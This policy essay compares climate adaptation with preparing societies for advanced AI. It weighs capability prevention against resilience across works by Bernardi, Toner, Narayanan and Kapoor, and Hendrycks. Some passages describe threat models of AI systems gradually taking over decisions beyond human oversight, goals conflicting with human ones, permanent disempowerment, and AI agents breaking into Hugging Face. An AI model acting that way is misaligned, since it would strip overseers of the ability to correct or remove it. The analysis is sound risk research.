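# What climate adaptation research teaches about preparing societies for advanced AI

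## Preventing harm and adapting to it, in climate policy and in AI

Governments respond to climate change through mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions so that the planet warms less, and adaptation, which means adjusting to the warming that happens anyway, for example by building flood defences or moving people off low ground. The usual definition of adaptation comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's *Annex II* (2022), a report glossary, defines adaptation as "the process of adjustment to actual or expected climate and its ...", with the aim of reducing harm or taking advantage of opportunities.

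People who work on the risks of advanced AI face a version of the same choice. Companies and governments can limit which capabilities get built and who has access to them, or a society can prepare itself so that dangerous capabilities do less damage once they spread. People writing about AI use "mitigation" for any measure that lowers a risk, including measures that a climate researcher would call adaptation. "Prevention" is a less ambiguous word in both fields for action at the source, such as cutting emissions or limiting AI capabilities and access to them.

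### Risk in a flood-prone town

Climate researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* defines separately. A hazard is an event or trend that may cause harm, such as a flood. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings or other things of value where the hazard could reach them. Vulnerability is their tendency to suffer harm, which covers both their fragility and their lack of means to cope.

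In an example with invented figures, a coastal town has 1,000 houses on low ground. Each year there is a 1% chance of a flood that reaches all of them and does £20,000 of damage to each. The expected damage is 0.01 × 1,000 × £20,000, or £200,000 a year. If the sea rises until the same flood has a 2% chance each year, the expected damage doubles to £400,000 a year.

The two parts of climate policy act on different terms of that sum. According to Ara Begum, Lempert and colleagues in *Chapter 1* of the same IPCC report, limiting greenhouse gases reduces the hazard, while adaptation reduces exposure and vulnerability. The town can do almost nothing about the world's emissions, but it can buy out half the households on the low ground (less exposure), or raise the wiring and fit flood doors so that a flood costs each house £10,000 (less vulnerability).

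In this simple calculation, the chance of a flood is multiplied by the damage it causes, so success at either prevention or adaptation reduces the value of the other. This matters to anyone dividing a budget between them. If the town's expected flood losses are £400,000 a year, a global effort that brings the chance of a flood back to 1% saves it £200,000 a year. If the town has already halved the damage per house, the same effort saves it only £100,000.

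The sum is only a teaching aid, though. In its guidance on the concept of risk, the IPCC (2021) describes risk as the result of "dynamic interactions" between hazard, exposure and vulnerability, each of which is uncertain and may change over time. For example, a sea wall may lead people to build behind it, which increases exposure. This is one route to maladaptation, where a measure meant to reduce vulnerability instead increases it, now or later, or shifts it to other people. The town may also reach a soft limit, where options exist but it can't use them, or a hard limit, where nothing it could do would avoid intolerable harm.

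Ara Begum and colleagues list anticipatory and reactive adaptation, which differ in timing, separately from planned and autonomous adaptation, which differ in intent. Residents who move uphill because they are tired of flooding, with no climate plan in mind, are adapting autonomously. A council that draws up a relocation scheme the week after a flood is both reacting and planning. The common contrast between "reactive" and "planned" adaptation therefore conflates whether anyone acts before the harm with whether anyone coordinates the response.

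The other distinction concerns depth. Incremental adaptation keeps the essentials of a system, and transformational adaptation changes them. Ara Begum and colleagues give a sea wall as an example of the first and new land-use rules with a programme of managed retreat from the shore as an example of the second, though they acknowledge that no definitive line separates the two. CoastAdapt, an Australian guide to coastal adaptation, illustrates the difficulty. Its few transformational cases include the relocation of Grantham in Queensland, but also the Thames Barrier in Britain and the Delta Works in the Netherlands, which are very large flood defences. All of these followed disasters that killed many people, the Queensland floods of 2010–11 and the North Sea flood of 1953. The IPCC's definition of transformational adaptation refers to change in anticipation of climate change, but in these cases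 people made deep changes only after the deaths. This pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to adapt to a hazard that might not give a smaller disaster as a warning first.

### A causal chain for harm from AI

Some researchers have applied the IPCC's scheme to AI almost unchanged. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and adds response as a fourth determinant. It counts a person's ethnicity, economic conditions and education among the factors that can make AI more harmful to them. This approach helps a regulator grade how serious a risk is, but is less useful for deciding where to intervene.

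The fullest guide to adapting to AI is *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024, revised January 2025). They define adaptation as lowering the harm that society can expect from "a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". Under this definition, a planner treats the capability and its spread as settled, as a coastal town treats the height of the sea, and asks what else society could change. Bernardi and colleagues draw the climate parallel themselves, and they call prevention "capability-modifying interventions".

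They give several reasons for wanting more adaptation. One is that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls quickly. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, needed an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A government that tried to police a fixed level of capability would have to watch ever smaller actors, eventually perhaps individual citizens. Another reason is that small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model if they have its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and weights can leak. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta offered it to researchers. Restrictions can also block beneficial uses, since limiting what a model knows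 about virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

The framework divides the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. It places one type of intervention just before each step. The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to a particular person to try to trick them into giving access to a computer system.

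In the first stage, development, a company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing personal messages. An intervention at this stage could change what the company builds. The company might avoid creating a harmful capability, train the model to refuse requests for fraudulent messages, or make the model's output easier to recognise as AI-generated.

The model then diffuses, meaning it becomes available to users, some of them criminals. Diffusion interventions govern who gets it and on what terms. The company can release it in stages, keep it on its own servers so the safeguards stay in place, or cut off customers who break the rules. These are the last interventions that count as prevention, and everything further along the chain is adaptation.

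Avoidance interventions make it harder or less attractive for a cybercriminal to use the model to automate messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The manufacturer can make its staff's names and contact details hard to find, and the state can build institutions that make punishment a credible threat. Military strategists call these approaches deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Although a court punishes after the crime, Bernardi and colleagues place punishment at this early point in the chain because the threat of it discourages people from committing the crime. Climate adaptation has no real counterpart to this, since deterrence works on people and not on hazards such as floods.

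The initial harm occurs if the messages succeed and the criminal gets into the company's files. Defence interventions lower the chance that an attack succeeds once it is under way. Examples include staff training, software that flags suspicious email, and a rule that only a few employees may open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

The impact is what follows from the break-in. The criminal might sell the files to a foreign state, which uses them to copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses, and people die as a result. Remedial interventions reduce the consequences of a break-in that does happen. The manufacturer could have put false documents on its servers. Governments could make it less tempting for engineers to work for the foreign state, since stolen documents are often of limited use without people who know how to apply them.

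The appropriate responses depend heavily on which harm the analyst picks at the start. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, Bernardi repeats the example with ordinary financial scams instead of arms secrets. Avoidance then means visible enforcement of the law, defence means better spam filters and public awareness, and remedy means insurance or compensation for victims. The capability and the trick are the same as in the arms-secrets version, where the remedy was counter-intelligence.

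Bernardi and colleagues fill in the adaptive part of the chain for other threats too:

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with AI-generated media | Criminalise interference; check that social media accounts belong to humans | Public awareness campaigns; records of where images and video came from; detection tools | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new vote |
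| Terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | International agreements on prosecution; better detection of intruders | AI that finds and patches flaws; networks for sharing information | Compensation; backup systems; rehearsed repair plans |

Some of these measures have precedents. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, in whole or in part. But Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claim for the merits of any measure on their list, which they offer as an aid to brainstorming. Their framework does not rank the measures against one another or against prevention.

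Staged release is a diffusion intervention, so it belongs to prevention, yet Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. (The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".) Here prevention makes adaptation more effective, and the delay is useful because society can adapt during it. In the example of the town facing floods, success with either prevention or adaptation lowered the value of the other. Whether the two replace or reinforce each other probably varies from threat to threat, and the right division of effort depends on which they do.

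### The cycle of adapting

A list of measures is useful only if someone keeps it up to date, so Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses the risks from AI, identifies and weighs possible responses, puts the chosen ones in place, and measures whether they work. The next round starts with whatever risk remains. Climate planners use much the same cycle, usually in five stages: awareness, assessment, planning, implementation, and monitoring and evaluation.

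For phishing, the cycle might begin when testers find, before release, that a new model writes unusually convincing fraudulent messages. Incident reports later show which firms criminals are attacking. Researchers compare staff training, warning software and tighter access rules by their cost and how much they interfere with legitimate work. Firms adopt the best measure and count how many employees still give away their passwords. If the number does not fall, they drop the measure and try another.

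The first step is useful because it provides early information. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws. The researchers expect the cycle to be harder to run for AI than for climate change or smoking, because the technology moves faster and the path from an AI system to a harm is often indirect. Even with smoking, it took decades to put measures in place after people widely understood the damage. Knowledge has to spread beyond specialists, institutions need money and technical skill, and countries have to coordinate.

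Bernardi's more hopeful precedent is road safety. Road deaths rose with traffic until around 1970, then began to fall even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped, and these are adaptation in the ordinary sense. But crumple zones, seat belts and airbags are changes to the car itself. Their nearest equivalent in AI is a safeguard that a developer builds into a model, which the framework would class as prevention. The history of road safety is therefore a good argument for combining prevention with adaptation, but a weaker one for relying on adaptation.

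### Losing control to AI decision-makers

The framework is hardest to apply to the gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions, which might include company boards, government departments and military commands, giving AI systems more and more decisions because each time the system looks cheaper or better than a person. These institutions may come to need AI auditors to check work that humans can no longer follow. The initial harm occurs when AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. The impact could be a run of bad decisions, a population that has forgotten how to manage without AI, or, if the systems' goals conflict with human ones, an existential catastrophe.

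For avoidance, they suggest that regulators restrict automation in certain high-stakes roles until AI systems have proved trustworthy, much as drug regulators require trials. For defence, they suggest requiring human approval for some decisions (a 2023 US Senate bill proposed this for nuclear launches), rigorous audits and protection for whistleblowers. For remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical positions, much as antitrust agencies act against corporate decisions that hurt consumers.

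These suggestions are thinner than the ones for phishing, partly because there is no criminal to deter. Each institution that automates is pursuing its own legitimate interest. The defence list also includes heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish even where humans cannot supervise them, but that is work on the systems themselves and hardly seems to count as adaptation. The remedy has the most serious problem. It needs an agency that can still recognise a harmful decision-maker and remove it, but the initial harm is the loss of that ability. Nearly all the useful work against this threat comes early in the chain.

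In a statement on the possible adverse effects of their paper, Bernardi and colleagues worry most that readers will take it as a call to do less about AI capabilities. They add that developers should not treat progress on adaptation as permission to take risks with deployment.

### What resilience means and how much of it exists

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt, meaning to keep the cycle running. The IPCC uses the word more broadly, for the capacity to cope with a disturbance in ways that preserve a system's essential function, identity and structure, while keeping the ability to learn and transform. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how ready countries are for shocks from AI, notes the tension between coping, which preserves a system, and adaptation, which may require a different one. For example, a flooded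 town can rebuild the same streets or move, and a bank hit by a wave of voice-cloning fraud can repair its voice-recognition login or stop treating a voice as proof of identity.

The most widely backed definition of societal resilience is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines it as how well a society's systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". For AI-enabled cyberattacks, multi-factor authentication helps an organisation resist. If attackers get in anyway, the organisation can absorb the attack by isolating infected machines while backup systems keep critical operations running, and recover by restoring data from offline copies. Incident reporting then helps it and others adapt before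 the next attack. "Adapt" is narrower here than in Bernardi's framework, where all four would count as adaptation.

Some measures classed as resilience also prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues include third-party audits before deployment among their measures for resisting shocks, but an audit that leads a company to hold back a model is prevention. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), which extends the country-level framework to companies, likewise includes measures that make adverse impacts less likely in adaptive capacity. Totals for "resilience" spending may therefore include prevention, depending on how the term is defined.

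Bengio and colleagues describe present efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most of the measures work against AI risks, and many of the examples come from older hazards that did not involve AI. A measure that works locally can also fall short if neighbouring systems fail. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed disrupted because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

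Funders have started to put money into resilience to AI. OpenAI committed $50 million to work that includes AI literacy, Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects, and the UK AI Security Institute offered grants worth up to £4 million in total. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to a set of causes, only one of which is technical work on resilience. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, so resilience funding is still small compared with the industry. But without evidence on effectiveness, nobody can assume that the next pound would do more good if spent on resilience than on prevention.

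### The question of proportion

Bernardi and colleagues want AI policy to include both prevention and adaptation, as climate policy does. The open question is how governments, companies and donors should divide additional money, attention and political effort between preventing dangerous AI capabilities and adapting to them.

The choice between prevention and adaptation should depend on how much expected harm one more unit of money or political effort would remove on each side, given what people have already done there. Past spending does not settle this. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but that figure only records where money went. The answer may differ between money and political effort. A company's budget for phishing training takes nothing away from a law on access to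 models, but the two may well compete for a minister's time. The answer will almost certainly differ between phishing, where adaptation can help a lot, and AI decision-makers that nobody can remove.

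## Arguments from the climate comparison for and against relying on resilience

No society has decades of experience with advanced AI, so people debating how to divide effort between prevention and adaptation mostly argue by analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the nuclear comparison, also mentions comparisons of AI to fire, first contact with aliens, the human brain and climate change.

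A list of resemblances is weak evidence. An analogy is stronger if someone can identify what caused the result in the older case and show that the same cause is at work in the new one. Nuclear nonproliferation, for example, has worked as well as it has largely because bombs need a scarce material that inspectors can track. Anyone who wants the same policy for AI has to find something scarce that AI needs and inspectors can track, and other resemblances between AI and bombs hardly matter. Analogies can also be useful without much similarity. The review found that authors use the nuclear case to show what will not work for AI and to get ambitious proposals considered. But a government cannot use any analogy to determine whether to spend a tenth of its budget on adaptation or half.

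Different analogies also tend to lead to different policy recommendations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects comparisons with electricity and the printing press, arguing that they understate the danger to national security. It compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons instead, and recommends nonproliferation. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and recommends resilience.

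### A capability that keeps getting cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner replies to Hendrycks and colleagues but accepts most of what they believe. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to hack a power grid or build a bioweapon, that enough people would want to try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. She disagrees with the conclusion that the only answer is to keep such models from most people permanently.

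Her reason is that while training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, matching a given level of performance soon gets cheaper, as it did with GPT-3. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Regulators can oversee the frontier by watching a few very large clusters, but to stop terrorists they have to control a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, that more people can reach every year. Toner compares this to a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium each year. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective, starting with enrichment plants and eventually extending to anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

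That leaves the adaptation buffer, the period when only a few companies have a capability and everyone else can learn roughly what criminals will be able to do next and prepare for it. Toner's examples include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models into common defensive software before attackers get equivalent ones, and stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting a capability earlier and by delaying the date when it becomes widely available, so her plan includes some prevention.

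Part of this disagreement is over what "nonproliferation" means. When Toner presses people who call for it, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is close to her own view. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues do mean denying access indefinitely.

She sets two limits on the argument. She does not "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also leaves out AI takeover, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument would have to exclude takeover anyway, since a buffer that begins when a capability reaches the frontier gives no protection against a danger that arises at the frontier.

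### Resilience as the main defence

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue by elimination that resilience should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. In their view, risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly because nobody can establish the risks well before people use a system. Legal liability works better, but causes are hard to prove and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful work. They favor resilience because it requires less foresight.

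They share Toner's view that falling costs will erode any attempt to deny access, and they add that such a policy is brittle because one leak of model weights or one cheaper training method can defeat a defence that depends on a single barrier. A market with few models is also vulnerable, since a flaw in one model affects every product that relies on it. Worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Defences further downstream work wherever the threat came from. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop a terrorist whether they learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

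Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. In a 2026 Knight Institute reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they point out that automated tools such as fuzzers, which bombard software with odd inputs to expose flaws, have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download. Defenders adopted these tools and gained more than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems under test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the wider transition to the internet was rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. This is a real precedent, but the victims could patch their systems and carry on, so it is much weaker evidence about a pathogen that spreads before anyone has a vaccine.

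Critics have mostly attacked a different claim in the 2025 essay, that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The case for resilience requires defenders to gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. It doesn't depend on slow adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor's reply makes clear, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to change its habits. Slow adoption would weaken the case, because if organisations such as hospitals and power companies take decades to absorb new technology, they will be slow to absorb defensive technology too.

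Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have done so little about resilience because it needs many bodies to act together. A government has to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies, build early warning systems and get information to the people who run schools and water plants. In the United States, veto points and procedures that have built up over decades make this hard. Restricting a few AI companies, by contrast, can take only an executive decision. It also puts the burden on the firms that create the risk, which people find morally satisfying.

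They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal process of government. They want a high bar for such measures, but accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

The diagnosis is plausible, but it is a problem for the people making it, because their strategy needs a competent state and they describe an incompetent one. A fair comparison would weigh resilience against prevention, each as governments are likely to deliver it, and neither side of this debate has made one.

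### The case for denying access

Hendrycks and colleagues start with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise but still killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A similar group with expert help from AI could cause far more harm.

They then sort technologies with both civilian and harmful uses by whether each one favours attackers or defenders, and by how far the harm can spread. If a technology favours defenders, it should circulate freely. If it favours attackers but does only local damage, the right policy is debatable. If it favours attackers and can cause a catastrophe, states should limit who gets it.

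They argue that AI for bioweapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure belongs in that restricted group. A pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. A water plant may run outdated software for years or decades because it can't shut down for an update or its supplier has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that everyone else has missed, while the defenders have to find them all. They make an exception for software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

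Hendrycks and colleagues think denial is feasible because AI depends on specialised chips. As evidence, they cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. Few companies can make these chips, and most of the chips sit in large data centres, so states could license their sale, inspect them and have them report their location, much as states track enriched uranium. AI companies would also guard their model weights and train their models to refuse dangerous requests.

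Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI favours attackers in cybersecurity. They and Toner also deny that controlling chips can limit the spread of AI for long in the way that controlling uranium limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They seem right about chips, because a correlation between computing and performance does not show how much computing the same performance will need in three years. But the point about old software is a good one, and it applies to Toner's plan too, because a buffer helps only operators who can install the fix before the buffer runs out.

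### The case for halting development

Toner concludes that control cannot last because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), accept that trend but conclude that a treaty must limit training runs and also stop the research that makes training more efficient. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the race to build AI far more capable than people. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer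 than 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could train it without permission.

Their case for going so far depends on separating harms humanity can survive from harms it can't. Cyberattacks, new biological weapons and mass unemployment might be unprecedented catastrophes, but humanity would probably survive them. An AI system that permanently disempowered humanity would leave nobody able to adapt. No one yet knows how to make such a system safe, and no method reliably predicts when a model will become dangerous. Regulators elsewhere refuse to accept risks hundreds of times smaller than a 10% chance of extinction. They argue that governments should therefore halt development before anyone trains such a system, for decades if necessary.

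Scher and colleagues also answer people who would rather build defences. They argue that advanced AI could produce many new technologies, and that defences would fail if even one were both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They call such a technology overwhelmingly likely but don't estimate the chance for each technology, on which the argument depends. As an invented example, if AI led to 20 new technologies, each with an independent 10% chance of being too difficult to defend against, the chance of at least one would be 88%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 18%.

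Hendrycks and colleagues share much of the fear but still reject a voluntary halt. They argue that militaries want the capabilities a halt would forbid and that, without verification, each side would expect the other to cheat. Scher and colleagues reply with a verification scheme that would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. They concede that the political will for this does not exist.

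Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also favors restriction, but for a different reason. He admires the essay on normal technology and grants that it seemed to fit the economic evidence of early 2026. But he worries that AI systems will start to build better AI systems, which will build better ones still, until new capabilities arrive faster than laws and governments can respond. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimates a 60% chance of reaching this point by 2028.

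Narayanan and Kapoor read Thompson as supporting extraordinary action, such as letting the government ban products it considers too dangerous to sell, and complain that he doesn't say where he would draw the line. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they also deny that they sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Neither point refutes Thompson's premise about speed, and if he is right, resilience faces the serious problem that Toner describes.

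### How earlier writers read the climate record

Writers who compare AI directly with climate change have drawn conflicting lessons, mostly because they look at different parts of the climate record.

Several writers see the climate record as a warning about starting prevention too late. A 2026 essay in Resources, an American magazine on environmental economics, describes AI as "climate change on steroids" because its worst risks may be only years away. It borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even an unlikely climate catastrophe justifies strong action to prevent it. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, contrasts forty years of climate institutions and spending with the handful of underfunded institutes that work on the risk of losing control of AI. Just Security's *The tragedy of AI governance* treats climate as the model of failed collective action and finds the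 same failure in AI.

Second Thoughts' 2023 blog essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is more optimistic about prevention. In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as in 2023, and hardly anyone could see how to stop warming without giving up prosperity. Progress came from decades of organising and a patchwork of subsidies, standards and research grants. The essay recommends that the AI safety movement build the same kind of political capital. This advice assumes that the serious risks are far off, which was easier to believe in 2023.

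Other writers point out that the climate movement neglected adaptation for a long time. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by someone who has spent a career on climate, recalls that adaptation was once "close to a dirty word". In 1992 Al Gore, the former US vice-president, called faith in it "ultimately a kind of laziness", though he had changed his mind by 2008. (Experiments can test whether preparing for a harm weakens the will to prevent it.) The essay suggests that people in AI safety may have a similar aversion to adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues offer some support for this, observing that efforts to manage today's less advanced AI rely heavily on adaptation, while efforts aimed at more advanced systems focus on the capabilities themselves.

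*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends borrowing adaptive management from environmental policy, which means revising rules as evidence comes in. It notes that AI laws often allow for revision without specifying what should trigger it. For example, the European Union can add systems to its list of high-risk uses, but it is unclear what information would prompt an addition. In *Is AI digital coal?* (2026), Steffen, who forecasts climate futures for a living, asks how people can "ruggedize for the fallout".

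*Notes from the other existential risk* also warns against waiting for a crisis. Hurricane Sandy and Pakistan's 2022 floods did not lead to change on the scale of the problem. The essay describes the same pattern after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People were shocked, then counter-arguments appeared, and then attention moved to other news. The great coastal defences were built after disasters, so a disaster may often be necessary for deep change but rarely enough.

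None of this shows how much prevention AI needs. That climate policy neglected adaptation proves only that such neglect can happen. The likenesses in these essays are real but general. Second Thoughts points out that many harms flow from one source in each case (greenhouse gases or AI capabilities), that many parties contribute, and that no level of effort is clearly good enough. The differences are more informative, and several of them affect how hard prevention is:

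| Difference | Effect on the balance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, while a few laboratories and a dozen or two states matter for frontier AI | Favours prevention while the numbers stay small | *Notes from the other existential risk* |
| Clean energy can now beat fossil fuels on price, but safe AI is unlikely to beat unsafe AI | Weakens prevention, which has to rely on rules | Second Thoughts |
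| Cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the economy, while AI safety measures cost comparatively little | Favours prevention | Second Thoughts |
| Red tape now mostly holds up clean energy, whereas in AI it slows the hazard | Favours prevention | Second Thoughts |
| Nobody expected fossil fuels to cure cancer, but developers are pursuing large benefits from AI | Favours adaptation, which keeps more of the benefits | *Notes from the other existential risk* |
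| Oil companies long denied the problem, while many AI developers admit theirs | Favours prevention, if the admissions are sincere | Second Thoughts |

The rows on cost and benefits depend on each other, because AI safety measures are cheap only if we ignore the benefits that a restriction delays, which could be very large. Steffen doubts that some of the admissions are sincere. He thinks people in AI sometimes advertise worst cases to make what they own or know seem more valuable, as if Exxon had boasted in 1972 about melting the ice caps.

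### Pace and adversaries

Planners have decades to adapt to warming. AI is likely to move faster, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that it involves more varied actors and more immediate competition. Rapid progress hurts adaptation before it hurts prevention, because a company can withhold a model in a day but a hospital needs longer to replace its computers. Suppose a hospital network needs three years to replace vulnerable systems, and criminals get a new capability one year after it appears at the frontier. The network is then open to attack for two years. If prevention delays the criminals by another year, it is open to attack for only one. If the hospitals have no plan to replace the systems, the extra year only postpones the attack. Rapid progress therefore strengthens the case for temporary prevention, provided adaptation starts at once. It does little to support lasting prevention,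 because the cost of building the same capability also falls sooner.

Unlike floods, criminals look for gaps in defences. If a town protects 90% of its houses equally well, it avoids about 90% of the flood damage. But if a country secures 90% of its water plants, attackers can go after the other 10%. Success rates from flood defence will therefore overstate what the same effort would achieve against people who change their methods in response.

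Adversaries undermine prevention as well, because they can smuggle chips, steal model weights and ignore licensing rules. Adapting to them can at least include deterring them. For fraud and other crimes with limited damage, adaptive opponents probably don't change the balance between prevention and resilience much. Where a single successful attack could start a pandemic, they shift the balance towards prevention.

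### What planners can know in advance

Prevention is harder for AI because there is no agreed unit for capability, let alone risk, whereas climate negotiators can set targets in degrees or tonnes. The usual substitute, the number of operations in a training run, goes out of date as methods improve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer, partly to clear scientific agreement about the danger and the existence of alternative technologies. AI policy has less scientific agreement to draw on and fewer alternative technologies.

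Even a good unit of measurement can mislead people. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people saw 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. The essay warns that arguments about when artificial general intelligence will arrive could mislead people in the same way.

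Unclear causes also make it harder to adapt to a particular AI threat. They are much less of a problem for broad measures such as disease surveillance, which help whatever the cause. In this respect, the climate comparison favours general resilience over both bans and narrowly targeted defences.

Exposure to harm is also harder to forecast for AI. A coastal town can map its low-lying houses decades ahead, while a general-purpose model may threaten anyone who relies on something it has just become able to break. *Global warming and artificial intelligence*, a scholarly chapter, describes both climate and technological change as marked by "risk, uncertainty, and ignorance". But AI offers a kind of warning that climate doesn't, because testers can examine a frontier model during the buffer before equivalent models spread. Toner cites OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving novices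 meaningful help with known biological threats, and infers that the buffer for that threat had already begun.

If testers find a capability early and report it, society has time to prepare, which strengthens the case for adaptation. Prevention becomes more important if the capability surprises its own developers, or if a new technique suddenly improves models already in circulation, because there is then no time to prepare.

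### A hazard that can help with the defence

AI can find flaws in software, monitor for disease outbreaks and help researchers design vaccines, whereas warming does not help anyone build a sea wall. This is the clearest difference between the two cases in favour of adaptation. It also makes a blanket restriction on AI more harmful, because it would take the tool away from defenders as well as attackers.

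AI stops helping defenders when the obstacle is something other than a lack of knowledge. An AI system might find a flaw in a water plant's software overnight, but someone still has to shut the plant down to install the repair. Toner therefore treats defensive AI as one part of her strategy and also wants many measures that don't involve AI. Giving defenders access before everyone else would capture much of the benefit of defensive AI and require only a modest amount of prevention.

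### Losses that nobody can undo

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and nobody can recall model weights once other people have downloaded them. But emissions build up gradually, so a year's delay in cutting them adds a year's worth of damage, while a single release of weights can put a capability beyond control in an afternoon. A company that holds a model back can still release it later, which is a good reason to be cautious about releasing it.

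Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions are also hard to undo, and that powers a government gains over one technology will carry over to the next. Their examples only partly support this. The United States eventually lifted its restrictions on encryption software, but Americans came to accept the surveillance powers that grew up after terrorists began using dynamite. On balance, irreversibility favours early prevention, preferably through restrictions with an expiry date.

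The strongest argument against relying on resilience is that AI could cause a loss from which societies could not recover. According to Second Thoughts, AI could kill everyone, whereas climate change could not plausibly do so. Societies adapt by learning from their losses, which they could not do after extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a halt, but they agree that people may get only one chance to control AI that improves itself.

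Weitzman's reasoning shows why even a small chance of an extreme loss could outweigh everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adaptation can halve ordinary losses of 100, which saves 50. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a loss of 100,000, and that prevention can cut that chance to 0.9%. Prevention then saves 100 on average, twice as much as adaptation. But if the true chance is 0.01% and prevention again cuts it by a tenth, it saves only 1 on average.

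Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI because there is no record of similar events to base them on, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. The result in the example does depend heavily on those guesses. But their objection doesn't particularly support adaptation. Someone who can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 0.01% has no reason to treat it as zero, and stockpiles and backups would do little about the risk in either case.

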